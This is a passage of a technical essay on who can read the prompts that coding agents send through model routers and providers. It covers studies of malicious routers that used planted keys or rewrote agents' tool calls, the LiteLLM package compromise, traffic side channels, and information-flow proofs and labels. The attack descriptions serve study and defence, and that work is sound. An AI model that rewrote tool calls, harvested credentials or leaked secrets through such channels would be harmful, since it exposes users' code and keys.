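If the accounts in the pool belong to the router's operator, the provider applies the terms of the operator's account, and the customer's own ZDR agreement with that provider doesn't cover the request.

Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS that hides plaintext from its operator. The router decrypts prompts in an enclave, a region of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read, and the customer's software checks which code the enclave is running before sending a prompt. This adds about six milliseconds per request. The operator still sees the timing and length of messages, and the provider still reads the text. The customer must also trust the hardware and someone's audit of the code. AEGIS is a research system, so the owner should assume that a router reads plaintext unless its operator offers a check like this.

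### What 428 routers did with planted keys

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's account of the full paper in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), the researchers opened an account on each router and used it to run a coding agent in a sandbox. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for suspicious network connections and file changes. They also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are planted keys with no legitimate use, so any use shows that someone has read them.

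At 17 free routers, someone later used a canary (decoy) AWS key that researchers had sent through the router. The researchers also lost less than $50 when one free router drained an Ethereum wallet whose private key they had exposed. Nine routers, including one paid router, rewrote the model's tool calls to run an attacker's code or install an attacker's package. One of the nine behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a short test would have missed it.

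None of the 28 paid routers used a planted AWS key, but the sample is too small to show that paying makes a customer safer. If paid routers misused keys at the free routers' rate of 17 in 400, or 4.25%, there would still be about a 30% chance (0.9575²⁸) that none in a random sample of 28 did so.

The count of 17 is also a minimum. A router's operator could copy a key and never use it, or copy source code, which triggers no alert. But the use of a key doesn't prove that the first router's operator took it, because another company further along the route may have done so.

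Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones use one of two open-source templates. The study excluded enterprise and invitation-only services, so its rates can't be applied to a gateway that a large company buys under contract.

### Where the decoy relays got their traffic

In the first of two further experiments on how prompts spread between routers, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see traffic from more than seven sessions of OpenAI's Codex agent.

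The researchers then set up deliberately weak routers on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that these decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts and then became part of working routes. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without asking the user.

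The users had probably never heard of the decoys. A developer might buy access from a reseller, which buys it from an aggregator. The aggregator uses the commercial router OpenRouter, which sends the request to a model host. The developer configures only the reseller's address, but all four companies can read the text. The researchers couldn't always tell how the traffic using their leaked key had reached them, so the experiments show that hidden stages exist but not how common they are.

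*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study, tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It covered a different part of the market, mostly services with English interfaces and ordinary payment methods. The study confirmed no malicious code in 3,332 responses, but its requests were harmless and standalone, and might not have triggered an attack aimed at long agent sessions.

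In Wu and colleagues' first round of tests, nine of the 20 routers gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's. A router that substitutes another model may send the prompt to a provider the customer never chose, although changed settings or cached answers could also explain the difference. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. These routers may have added hidden text or counted tokens differently, and the customer can't see which. Wu and colleagues also point out that testing responses can't reveal whether a router keeps the messages.

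### The LiteLLM compromise

A company can avoid an unknown operator by running its own router. LiteLLM is a popular open-source program for this, but attackers used it to steal credentials in March 2026.

On March 24, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious versions searched the machines they ran on for cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys and other secrets, and sent what they found to a domain that looked official but wasn't. A router is an especially useful target for such malware because it holds keys for every provider it uses.

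LiteLLM's list of what the program searched for doesn't include prompts. But the malicious code was in the router's main server file, where it could have read them, so a company that ran the malicious version as a router should treat the prompts sent through it as possibly exposed. LiteLLM says that customers of LiteLLM Cloud and users of the official Docker image were not affected. The Docker image uses fixed versions of its components, while a company that automatically installed the latest version of LiteLLM could have received the malicious one. Some agent frameworks install LiteLLM as a component, so a team could have been affected without choosing to use it.

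LiteLLM suspects that the attackers stole credentials through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner in its release process, and *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) also points to Trivy. Help Net Security attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a malicious public package instead of a private one with the same name. The Trivy explanation is more plausible because the malicious versions appeared under LiteLLM's own name on PyPI.

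Ordinary bugs can expose the same keys. Crosley describes a flaw that let any logged-in user of a company's router redirect a request, along with the provider's key, to another address. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in August 2026. A company that runs its own router therefore has to update it promptly and control who can use it, but should check each new version before installing it.

### How an outage changes the route

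Suppose the company in the running example runs its own router, which normally uses OpenAI under a ZDR agreement and switches to Claude on Amazon Bedrock when OpenAI fails. OpenAI stops responding at call 20, so the router sends that call to Amazon and converts the answer to the usual format. The agent carries on, and OpenAI recovers at call 21.

Because the scaffold resends the history, that one request gives Amazon the private source code, the customer record and the access key, and the developer may not notice.

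The terms can also change even if the provider stays the same. Xie and colleagues describe routers that switch between accounts when one fails or reaches its limit. If the first account has ZDR and the second doesn't, OpenAI can keep the same request in a log for 30 days.

The router can change the model name in a response, so the name is poor evidence of the route a request took. A company that runs its own router can instead log each request's destination and the account used. The data's owner has to approve each fallback in advance, because nobody is likely to read a new host's terms, such as Amazon's, during an outage.

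### Listing the companies for one agent

Tracing the route starts with the address in a captured request, which identifies the first company outside the customer's own systems. If that company runs a router, the customer needs its complete list of hosts and fallbacks, including any other routers. For each provider or cloud seller, the customer then identifies the data processor and reads that processor's list of subprocessors.

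Tools and monitoring can also send data to companies that aren't on the route to the model. Anthropic warns that when its web fetch tool opens a page, the site's publisher may keep the requested URL. If the customer exports records of agent activity to a monitoring service, that service keeps them under its own terms.

For the agent above, the main routes would look like this.

| Route | Companies that may read the prompt |
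|---|---|
| Own router, then OpenAI with ZDR | OpenAI and its affiliates, Cloudflare, the six cloud companies, and possibly moderators if OpenAI flags the text |
| Own router, then Claude on Bedrock | Amazon and any companies that its documentation adds |
| A reseller's router | The reseller, every router and host it uses, and their subprocessors |

If the company's own router runs on a rented cloud machine, the cloud company also belongs in the first two rows. The company can complete the last row only if the reseller discloses its suppliers and the company has reason to believe the disclosure. Until then, the company should send only public data by that route.

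## Counting the model call as an output in a confidentiality proof

A company that knows who can read prompts on a route may want proof that its scaffold never sends those readers the cloud access key. Tests cover only the runs someone tried. A formal proof covers every run, but only as the proof describes the program. A common way to describe a model call leaves out the provider, so a proof that uses it can succeed even if the agent sends the provider a secret.

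### Replacing the model with an arbitrary answer

Nobody can specify exactly what a large language model will return, so people who verify agents often replace the model call with an arbitrary value and prove that the program behaves properly whatever that value is. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which adds agent calls to a programming language, models the language model as an arbitrary function that returns a program. In *LACUNA* (2026), a compiler checks any code the model writes before it runs, so the guarantee depends on the compiler, not the model. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) goes further and lets an attacker choose the answers of a model that reads untrusted text.

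This approach works well for a rule such as "the agent never deletes this file". The verifier lets the model return any text and checks that no text leads to a deletion. The real model's answer is one of those texts, so if the proof succeeds, the real agent can't delete the file. The proof may fail because of an answer the real model would never give. For this guarantee to hold, the verifier must also allow for errors and missing answers, and the call must do nothing except return an answer. If the provider runs a tool that can write to the company's storage, the verifier has to model the tool as well.

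*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls this kind of rule a trace property. A trace is the record of one run, and anyone can check a trace property one trace at a time. If no trace in a set contains a deletion, no trace in any subset does either. Refinement means replacing a set of traces with one of its subsets, so it never breaks a trace property.

### How the secret disappears from the program

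The following program reads a secret, sends it to a model, ignores the answer and prints 0.

```
h = read_secret()
x = model(h)
print(0)
```

With an arbitrary value in place of the call, it becomes:

```
h = read_secret()
x = any_value()
print(0)
```

The new program never uses `h` after reading it, so a verifier can correctly prove that the program's output doesn't depend on `h`. But in the original program, the provider received `h` in full.

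The error is in replacing the model call with `any_value()`. The call sends text to another company and gets text back, but `any_value()` only returns text. This error can also invalidate proofs of trace properties that concern what the program sends. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. If `read_secret()` reads a file, the original program breaks this rule, but the modified program obeys it because it never uses the network.

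Several recent papers on agent security leave the provider out of their analysis, sometimes for good reasons. *Kairos* (2026), which monitors everything an agent does to the outside world, treats the channel to the provider as internal and assumes that the provider doesn't collude with an attacker. A company can drop that assumption by running the model on its own machines. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) places the model inside the agent, which is suitable for studying attackers who plant instructions in what the agent reads. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines an agent's behaviour by what the model returns.

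*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) lists seven channels through which agents can leak private data, including messages between agents and the arguments of tool calls. It describes the list as complete for its threat model, but the list omits the prompt sent to the provider. A company could pass a test of all seven channels and still send its access key to the provider with every call.

### Comparing what the provider receives in two runs

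To repair the proof, the verifier replaces the call with an output to the provider followed by an arbitrary input.

```
h = read_secret()
send(provider, h)
x = receive(provider)    # any value
print(0)
```

The verifier can now ask whether changing `h` changes anything the provider sees. If it doesn't, the program has the property that Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, named noninterference. In their definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands *w* and delete the commands of the first group, *G*, which leaves *P*<sub>G</sub>(*w*). Every user *u* in the second group must see the same output either way:

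*w*<sub>u</sub> = *P*<sub>G</sub>(*w*)<sub>u</sub>

When the secret is a piece of data rather than a series of commands, the usual test compares two runs that differ only in the secret.

| | Run with h = 0 | Run with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output | 0 | 0 |
| Text sent to the provider | 0 | 1 |

Someone who reads only the printed output can't tell the runs apart, but the provider can. The program therefore satisfies noninterference for the reader and violates it for the provider.

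Goguen and Meseguer's model has a function that gives each user's output, which they assume includes everything the system reveals to that user. They acknowledge that users may learn things in other ways but don't try to describe them. If the verifier doesn't list the provider as a user, the definition has no provider output to compare. Anyone relying on such a proof should therefore check which observers it includes and what each one sees.

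The verifier also has to decide what may differ between the two runs. Suppose the company in the running example lets the provider read its source code and the customer record but not the access key. The verifier keeps the code and the record the same in both runs and changes only the key. Requests 1 to 3 are identical. Request 4, which the scaffold sends after the agent has read the .env file, contains a different key in each run, so the proof fails there. If the verifier let the source code differ too, the proof would fail for every useful coding agent, since the model can't work on code that the provider doesn't receive.

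### Publishing an answer that might be the secret

Now suppose the company lets the provider read `h`, a single secret bit, and wants to hide it only from the public. The program publishes the model's answer.

```
h = read_secret_bit()
send(provider, h)
b = receive(provider)    # 0 or 1
publish(b)
```

If `b` is arbitrary, the public might see 0 or 1 whether `h` is 0 or 1. The set of possible outputs doesn't depend on `h`, so the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference, which considers only which outputs are possible. But the real model might repeat its prompt.

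| Secret bit h | What the proof allows the program to publish | What it publishes if the model repeats its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The proof allows every run of the real system, which was enough to show that the agent never deletes a file. It isn't enough to show confidentiality, because the proof also relies on runs that the real system never produces. When the program publishes 1, `h` stays secret only if the program could also have published 1 when `h` was 0. If the real model makes that impossible, the published bit reveals `h`.

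Clarkson and Schneider give almost the same example, in which a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit is refined into one that always outputs the secret. They conclude that noninterference is not a property of individual traces, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. They call such properties of whole sets of traces hyperproperties.

McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) had already shown that the problem affects possibilistic security properties in general. His example starts with a system that allows every trace, so any public behaviour is compatible with any secret input. He then keeps only the traces in which the system repeats its secret input as public output one step later. He points out that removing possible outputs can open a channel that previously carried no information. *A Few Remarks About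 Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) notes that people often call this the refinement paradox, but suggests that the name may be an overstatement.

Possibilistic noninterference can also miss a leak when the proof describes the real model exactly. Suppose the model returns `h` 90% of the time and the opposite bit 10% of the time. Both outputs are possible whatever `h` is, so the program passes. But if the public initially considers 0 and 1 equally likely, a published 1 makes it 90% likely that `h` is 1. On average, the published bit reveals roughly 0.53 bits of information about `h`.

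### Using the same model in both runs

One solution is to require that the public see the same output in both runs. This is observational determinism, and Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves it. A violation is a pair of traces that start out looking the same to the public and later look different. Refinement only removes traces, so it can't introduce such a pair.

However, observational determinism is too strict when each answer is arbitrary. For example, suppose a program sends the model the word "hello" and publishes the reply. The model might reply 0 in one run and 1 in the other, so the program fails the test even though the secret never left the machine. Murray and Lowe's *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* describes false violations of this kind, which result from comparing inconsistent behaviours from different refinements.

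A verifier can avoid them by treating the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to answers, and using the same function in both runs. The proof has to succeed for every possible function. The "hello" program passes, because equal prompts now get equal answers. The program that publishes the answer to `h` fails, because one of the possible functions returns its prompt unchanged. Real models' answers are partly random, so the function should also take the random choices as an input, and the verifier should use the same choices in both runs.

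*Language-Based Agent Control* models the language model as a function that takes the prompt as an argument. Passing an argument to a mathematical function doesn't disclose it to anyone, so a verifier would still need to treat each call as an output that sends the prompt to the provider.

Another approach is to replace the arbitrary choice with known probabilities. In *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012), a program that publishes a fair coin flip can't be refined into one that publishes the secret, because the secret isn't a fair coin flip. A company can't use this for a hosted model, since it has no reason to think that a model that has read the secret will answer with the fixed probabilities of a coin flip. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) avoids the problem by excluding specifications in which an observer can see arbitrary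 choices, so a verifier couldn't describe a published model answer as arbitrary.

### What the LLMbda theorem proves

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proves a noninterference theorem for it in Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every value has a label, such as secret or untrusted, and results inherit the labels of whatever influenced them. `send` adds text to a conversation with the model, and `recv` gets the model's answer. `fork` runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original.

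The theorem shows that if two starting points look the same to an observer who may see only certain labels, then each possible final result, as this observer sees it, is equally likely from either, apart from differences due to runs that never finish. This holds for every level of observer and every program in the language, including agents that run code the model has written.

The theorem therefore rules out the leak through a published answer. The model has the same probabilities in both runs, and its answer inherits the conversation's label, so if the conversation contains a secret, the answer counts as secret too and a public observer can't see it.

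The exception for unfinished runs allows only a limited difference in visible results. If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the probability of any set of visible results can differ by at most 3 percentage points, the average of the two failure rates. Retries can make even a small exception serious. Garby and colleagues describe a leak of this kind in CaMeL, a system that protects agents from prompt injection. CaMeL tracks labels inside its interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter retries blocked attempts. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can reveal one bit, so an attacker who can keep triggering retries could extract a 128-bit key in 128 attempts.

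The observer in the theorem sees the final value and the final conversation, as far as their labels allow, but not the requests made along the way. When `send` adds text to the conversation, it raises the conversation's label to match but doesn't check whether the provider may read the text. Under these rules, the following program satisfies the theorem.

```
let _ = fork @(["S"]:h) in 0
```

The label "S" marks `h` as secret, and `@` sends it to the model and gets an answer. The `fork` operation then restores the earlier conversation, and the program returns 0. If the run finishes, the final state is the same whatever `h` is, but the provider has received `h`. The language's formal rules record the model's answers but not the prompts. The proofs treat the model as a fixed function and don't cover the code that makes the HTTP request.

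This doesn't make the theorem wrong, but Garby and colleagues' summary, that secrets never reach public outputs, holds only if requests to the provider don't count as outputs. They wanted to stop prompt injection, and an agent they wrote in LLMbda did so in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on a banking benchmark.

The theorem also assumes that the model's answer depends only on the current conversation. If the provider kept text from a forked conversation and used it in later answers, perhaps through a memory feature or by training on it, a secret could reappear in a conversation labelled public. So the proof relies on some of the provider's promises that a customer can't check.

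A developer could protect the provider channel with LLMbda's `assert` operation, which stops the run if a value's label exceeds a given limit. Before each `send`, the developer would assert that the provider may read the text. They would also have to check the labels inside records, because `assert` examines only the outermost label, while `send` transmits the whole record. To prove that this works, someone would need to add the prompts to what the observer sees and prove the theorem again.

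### Calls that give away a secret they don't contain

A program can reveal a secret to the provider without including it in any prompt.

```
if h == 1:
    model("hello")
print(0)
```

The provider receives a request only if `h` is 1. A filter that searches prompts for the secret would find nothing, but the repaired proof detects the leak if the verifier compares the full sequence of requests in each run. That sequence is empty in one run and contains "hello" in the other. A company might write such a program without noticing the leak, for example by asking a model to review only the accounts that the company suspects of fraud.

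While the conversation is still public, LLMbda stops a program from sending text if the decision to send it depends on a secret. Once the program has sent something labelled secret, the conversation becomes secret too, and LLMbda allows the same call. This protects the conversation from a public observer but doesn't hide the call from the provider.

A prompt's length can also leak information about a secret. If a scaffold replaces each character of a password with an asterisk, the provider learns the password's length. A verifier can detect this leak by comparing the exact text of two prompts built from passwords of different lengths.

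Timing is harder, because many proofs don't include a clock. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* explicitly leaves out timing. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) treats an outside company that checks an agent's actions for safety as an observer that might try to infer private data, but its analysis compares inputs only when the public layout and the schedule of requests are the same. If a secret affects when the agent makes a request, the company could learn something that the analysis doesn't cover. An operator could send requests of a fixed size at fixed times, but would have to pay for padding and unnecessary calls.

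### What a network observer can learn from encrypted replies

Someone who watches the network can't read the prompts, but can see the size and timing of encrypted packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this reveals what a conversation is about. Many services stream a reply, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the text but not its length, so the sequence of packets approximately records the lengths of the pieces and the pauses between them.

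McDonald and Bar Or sent each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times. They also sent each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested them on versions of the question held back from training.

They then estimated how well the attack would work if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations without flagging any others.

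The precision was 100% because there were no false alarms in a fairly small sample, and a single one would have reduced it to a few per cent. For several of the other models, precision was 2.3% when the classifier found 10% of the relevant conversations, which is what one false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative interpretation. The experiment shows that encrypted traffic can reveal a topic, but it tested only one topic and doesn't establish how reliably someone could monitor millions of real conversations.

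OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or didn't respond. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to streamed replies. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this reduced the classifier's score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical to exploit with current techniques, though a better attack could change that. Sending several words at a time and adding fake packets also helped, but neither gave complete protection.

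McDonald and Bar Or tested single questions, not agents. An agent that makes 40 calls gives an observer much more traffic to analyse, and they expect longer conversations to reveal more, but they didn't measure this. When nobody is watching an agent's replies appear, its operator can turn streaming off where the provider allows it. The observer would still see the total size of each reply and how long it took. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which researchers inferred the output language of a translation from the total response time alone.

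A proof that covers network observers needs to list them separately from the provider, with packet sizes and times as the outputs they observe. Other customers of the same provider may need to be listed too. According to McDonald and Bar Or, earlier researchers showed that an attacker on the same machine could infer other users' prompts by sending guesses and measuring which ones got faster responses because of a shared cache.

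## Giving the provider a place in an information-flow lattice

A verifier who lists the provider as an observer still has to specify which data the provider may see. Other companies on the route may be entitled to see less. Labels can record these limits so that a program can check them before each request.

### From security classes to sets of readers

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns every piece of data to a security class and defines which classes may flow into which. The classes form a lattice, and when a program combines data from two of them, the result belongs to their join, the lowest class at or above both.

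*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) builds labels from principals, such as users and groups. Each label contains one or more policies, each with an owner and a set of readers. A principal may read the data only if every policy allows it. Leaving owners aside for now, we can treat a label as the set of principals who may read the data.

*A Theory of Information-Flow Labels*, by Montagu, Pierce and colleagues, defines this reader model exactly. A label is either a finite set of principals or the set of all principals, and a smaller set is a higher label. Data may always move to a higher label, because that only removes readers.

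Write *r*(*x*) for the readers of item *x*. A prompt built from several items may go only to principals who may read all of them, so the scaffold intersects the sets:

*r*(prompt) = *r*(*x*₁) ∩ *r*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *r*(*x*ₙ)

The scaffold may send the prompt on a route with audience *A* only if

*A* ⊆ *r*(prompt)

The request is blocked if any company in the audience isn't a permitted reader. Myers and Liskov attach labels to output channels for the same purpose, and warn that these labels must match reality. For example, a printer's label must identify everyone who can read what it prints. The rule for prompts likewise depends on a complete list of the companies on the route.

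In Myers and Liskov's model, handing private data to an untrusted program is not a leak if the program obeys the label rules. In their example, Bob gives his tax data to a program called WebTax, and a trusted platform prevents WebTax from passing it on. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, where the customer can't enforce label rules. Myers and Liskov describe the reverse case, in which WebTax runs on a computer that Bob completely controls and its maker can't expect to keep its database secret from him. Sending a prompt to a provider is therefore a release of information, and the provider needs to be a principal.

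### Four prompts on four routes

Let C be the company, P the provider, S a subprocessor and R a router. Anyone may read the documentation, {C, P, S} may read the source code, {C, P} the customer record and {C} the key. The agent reads one of these items before each of its first four calls, and with each call the scaffold resends everything from the earlier ones.

| Newest item in the prompt | Readers of the whole prompt | Routed {C, P, S, R} | Direct {C, P, S} | Direct, no subprocessor {C, P} | Local model {C} |
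|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documentation | Everyone | Send | Send | Send | Send |
| 2. Source code | {C, P, S} | Block | Send | Send | Send |
| 3. Customer record | {C, P} | Block | Block | Send | Send |
| 4. Access key | {C} | Block | Block | Block | Send |

If the key stays in the history, prompts 5 to 40 also have the label {C}. All 37 requests that contain the key would have to go to the local model, even a request for only a spelling correction in the documentation.

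The company can prevent this by limiting how high the label may rise. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) describes LIO, a Haskell library that keeps a current label for a running program and raises it when the program reads something more sensitive. LIO also has a clearance, an upper bound on the current label. With a clearance of {C, P}, the agent can't read the key, because {C} is a higher label than {C, P}. The agent has to work without the key, but it can make the remaining calls on the direct route, without the subprocessor.

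In this example, the prompt takes the newest item's label because each new item has fewer readers than the one before. A prompt can also have fewer readers than any single item in it. Suppose a second customer lets S but not P read its record, perhaps because S hosts the company's backups. That record's label is {C, S}. A prompt that compares the two customers' records has the label {C, P} ∩ {C, S} = {C}, so only the local model can make the comparison.

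A policy's owner decides whether to add a reader. The company owns the policy on its source code, so it could let R read the code. If the customer owns the policy on its record, the company can't relax that policy by itself.

The model's reply may repeat anything in the prompt, so it should start with the prompt's label. Otherwise, the scaffold could send the customer record to P, receive an unlabelled summary and forward it to R. Myers and Liskov warn that a round trip between two computers can strip data of its label in this way.

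A lattice can't express every policy. In Denning's model, if two items may each flow to a destination, their combination may flow there too, even though, as noted earlier, harmless items can be revealing together. If a full set of meeting records should have fewer readers than any single record, the owner has to give the collection its own label, and the scaffold has to detect when a prompt contains the collection.

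### What a public/secret lattice gets wrong

Denning's simplest lattice has two classes, confidential and unconfidential, often called secret and public. The company would probably label the documentation public and everything else secret. It then has to decide which class to assign to the provider.

If the provider and the other outside companies count as public, only the documentation may leave. This blocks three combinations that the table permits: the source code on either direct route, and the customer record on the route without the subprocessor. The agent can't do its job under this rule, so somebody will be tempted to relabel the source code as public. That label would also let the code go to R or onto a public website.

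If the model call counts as part of the trusted system, no check applies to it, so all 16 combinations in the table go through, including the six that should be blocked. Three of those six send the key to an outside company.

Adding levels helps only if the reader sets are nested. Four levels would reproduce the table, because everyone who may read the key may also read the record, and so on down to the documentation. But the second customer's record doesn't fit into this order, because neither {C, P} nor {C, S} contains the other.

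### One permission for each item and recipient

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that makes the distinctions two levels can't express. GAAP treats the model's provider as an external service, like an airline or an email host, and records whether each private item may be shared with each outside party. If an agent's program tries to show the model an item with no recorded decision for the provider, GAAP pauses the program and asks the user.

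The parties allowed to receive an item form its reader set. A call that would disclose several items to several parties needs permission for every pair of item and party, which is equivalent to the subset rule. GAAP also uses annotations to identify a call's recipients. For example, sending an email discloses its text to the email provider as well as the addressee. A developer could annotate a model call with P, S and R in the same way.

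GAAP logs disclosures to a service and treats the service's later replies as possibly containing the disclosed data. This precaution is sensible for a provider that stores conversations, because a reply tomorrow could draw on a record the agent sent today. The reply may therefore need a higher label than the current prompt.

In Stanley and colleagues' tests, GAAP blocked every data disclosure attack and reduced the task success rate by at most 10%. But GAAP treats the user's prompt as public, so it does not protect a password typed there. The provider also learns the names of the stored items and the timing of the prompts. GAAP is designed for personal assistants that use well-defined tools. Stanley and colleagues note that coding agents are harder to analyse because they run improvised shell scripts. One such command printed the Azure key in the process list described earlier, and a label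 on the .env file would not have prevented that.

### Adding a limit on storage

Denning also describes lattices that combine two simpler ones. For example, the ADEPT system paired a military-style secrecy level with a set of categories. The same construction can pair a set of readers with a maximum storage time, although Denning didn't apply it to time.

A label then has the form (*r*, *t*), where *t* is the longest period in days for which a recipient may keep the data. A shorter limit makes the label higher. To combine two items, the scaffold intersects their reader sets and takes the smaller limit:

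(*r*₁, *t*₁) joined with (*r*₂, *t*₂) = (*r*₁ ∩ *r*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂))

A route's storage time *d* is the longest that any outside recipient on it keeps the text. The scaffold may send the prompt only if *A* ⊆ *r* and *d* ≤ *t*.

Suppose the documentation has no storage limit, the source code has a limit of 30 days, and the customer record has a limit of 0 days. Prompt 2 then has the label ({C, P, S}, 30). It may go to a provider with a 30-day log, but not to one with a 55-day log, even if the audience is acceptable. Prompt 3 has the label ({C, P}, 0), so it needs a zero-retention route. If a router keeps requests for 30 days, the route's storage time is at least 30 days, even if the provider stores nothing.

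Exceptions make *d* harder to choose. A provider's terms may say that it deletes most prompts after 30 days but keeps flagged sessions for two years. A company can record both 30 and 730 and let the owner of each item decide which one to compare with the limit. A court may also require the provider to keep prompts under a litigation hold, which has no fixed length, so storage could last longer than 730 days.

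Resending the history also restarts the retention period. If a developer resumes a session after 20 days, the scaffold sends the source code again, and a 30-day log will hold the new copy until day 50. If the owner wants every copy gone 30 days after the first disclosure, the scaffold has to add the 20 elapsed days to *d* before the comparison.

### What a contract changes

Suppose P promises not to train on the company's prompts and to delete them after 30 days. P's machines still decrypt every request, so P stays in the audience. But the promise may persuade the owner of the source code to accept P as a reader. The contract therefore affects both the storage time in the terms and *r*, the set of readers an owner permits.

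The distinction matters because removing P from the audience instead would let the access key reach P. If the company did this on the direct route without the subprocessor, the recorded audience would shrink from {C, P} to {C}. The key's label is also {C}, so the check would permit the scaffold to send the key to P.

To avoid this mistake, the company can record ability and permission separately and note the evidence for each.

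| Record | Example entry for P | Evidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it read the text? | Yes | P's machines decrypt requests | Encryption that P can't undo |
| What may it do with the text? | Process it, but not train on it | Contract and its date | New terms |
| How long may it keep the text? | 30 days | Contract and its date | New terms, a flag or a court order |

A scaffold can check that the recorded 30 days is within an item's limit, but it can't check that P deletes anything on day 30. If the company logs these decisions, it should label the storage time as promised, not verified.

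Sometimes a contract does shrink the audience. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) can remove from it the subprocessors that OpenAI excludes under ZDR, but should record that it relied on OpenAI's word. An AEGIS router offers better evidence, because the customer's software can check the code that keeps plaintext from the operator. The owner of something irreplaceable, such as Samsung's yield code, might accept only evidence it can check this way.

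Likewise, the route {C, P} exists only if S can't obtain the plaintext, perhaps because P runs the model on its own machines. A promise by S not to look at the prompts wouldn't create one.

### Staff, intruders and courts

Besides the companies themselves, their staff, intruders or courts might read a prompt. Modelling any of these as a separate principal is worthwhile if it would change a decision about at least one item on one route. Otherwise, a written assumption is simpler.

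Myers and Liskov's model can already represent provider staff. One principal can act for another, and anyone who can act for a permitted reader counts as a reader too. Myers and Liskov use this to represent groups, whose members can read whatever the group can. If P is such a group, a label that permits P to read also covers the employees who can open P's logs. The company needs a separate principal for those employees only if some route lets P's machines read the text while keeping P's staff out, as the systems with customer-held keys are supposed to do. An owner of privileged legal documents might then permit the machines but not the staff.

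The subprocessor S has to remain a separate principal that does not act for P, even though it works on P's behalf. If a developer recorded that S acts for P, S would count as a reader of everything P may read, and the customer record would pass the check on the route {C, P, S}.

*An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (2025) describes an attacker by the principals it controls. With this approach, the worked table also shows how much a break-in could expose. The alternative is to add an intruder to every audience, since one might break into any machine. That would block every prompt except those that anyone may read, even on the local model, because no owner would list an intruder as a permitted reader.

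| The intruder controls | What it may obtain if the scaffold followed the rule |
|---|---|
| R | Documentation |
| S | Documentation and source code |
| P | Documentation, source code and the customer record |
| C | Everything, including the key |

The storage limit determines how far back an intruder can look. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days, an intruder who gets in today can read about a month of past prompts, and any new ones until someone notices the breach.

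A court presents a similar problem, because it can order both C and P to produce their files. If every audience included the court, even the local model couldn't receive the key. The company can instead assume that a court may order any recipient to preserve or hand over whatever it stores, and use the storage limit to reduce how much recipients store. A separate principal makes sense when only some routes are exposed to the court or government in question. If a customer's contract forbids storing its data where a particular government could demand it, the company can add that government to the audience of every route through its territory.

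### Disjunction-category labels in Language-Based Agent Control

A company can use an existing label system. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, agents act by writing Haskell programs, and a type checker rejects any program that violates the developer's policy before it can run. The implementation, ELBA, uses LIO for information-flow control, with disjunction-category (DC) labels, which were designed for parties that don't trust each other (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, *Disjunction Category Labels*, 2012).

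A DC label contains two logical formulas, one for secrecy and one for integrity. *Cryptographically Secure Information Flow Control on Key-Value Stores* (2017) explains that "A or B" in a secrecy formula means either principal can read the data, while "A and B" means they can read it only together. Data may flow to a destination if the destination's secrecy formula implies the data's secrecy formula. When a program combines data, it joins the secrecy formulas with "and".

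The running example translates directly. The documentation's formula is *true*, which lets anyone read it. The source code has "C or P or S", the customer record "C or P", and the key "C". The first three items together have the formula:

*true* and (C or P or S) and (C or P) = C or P

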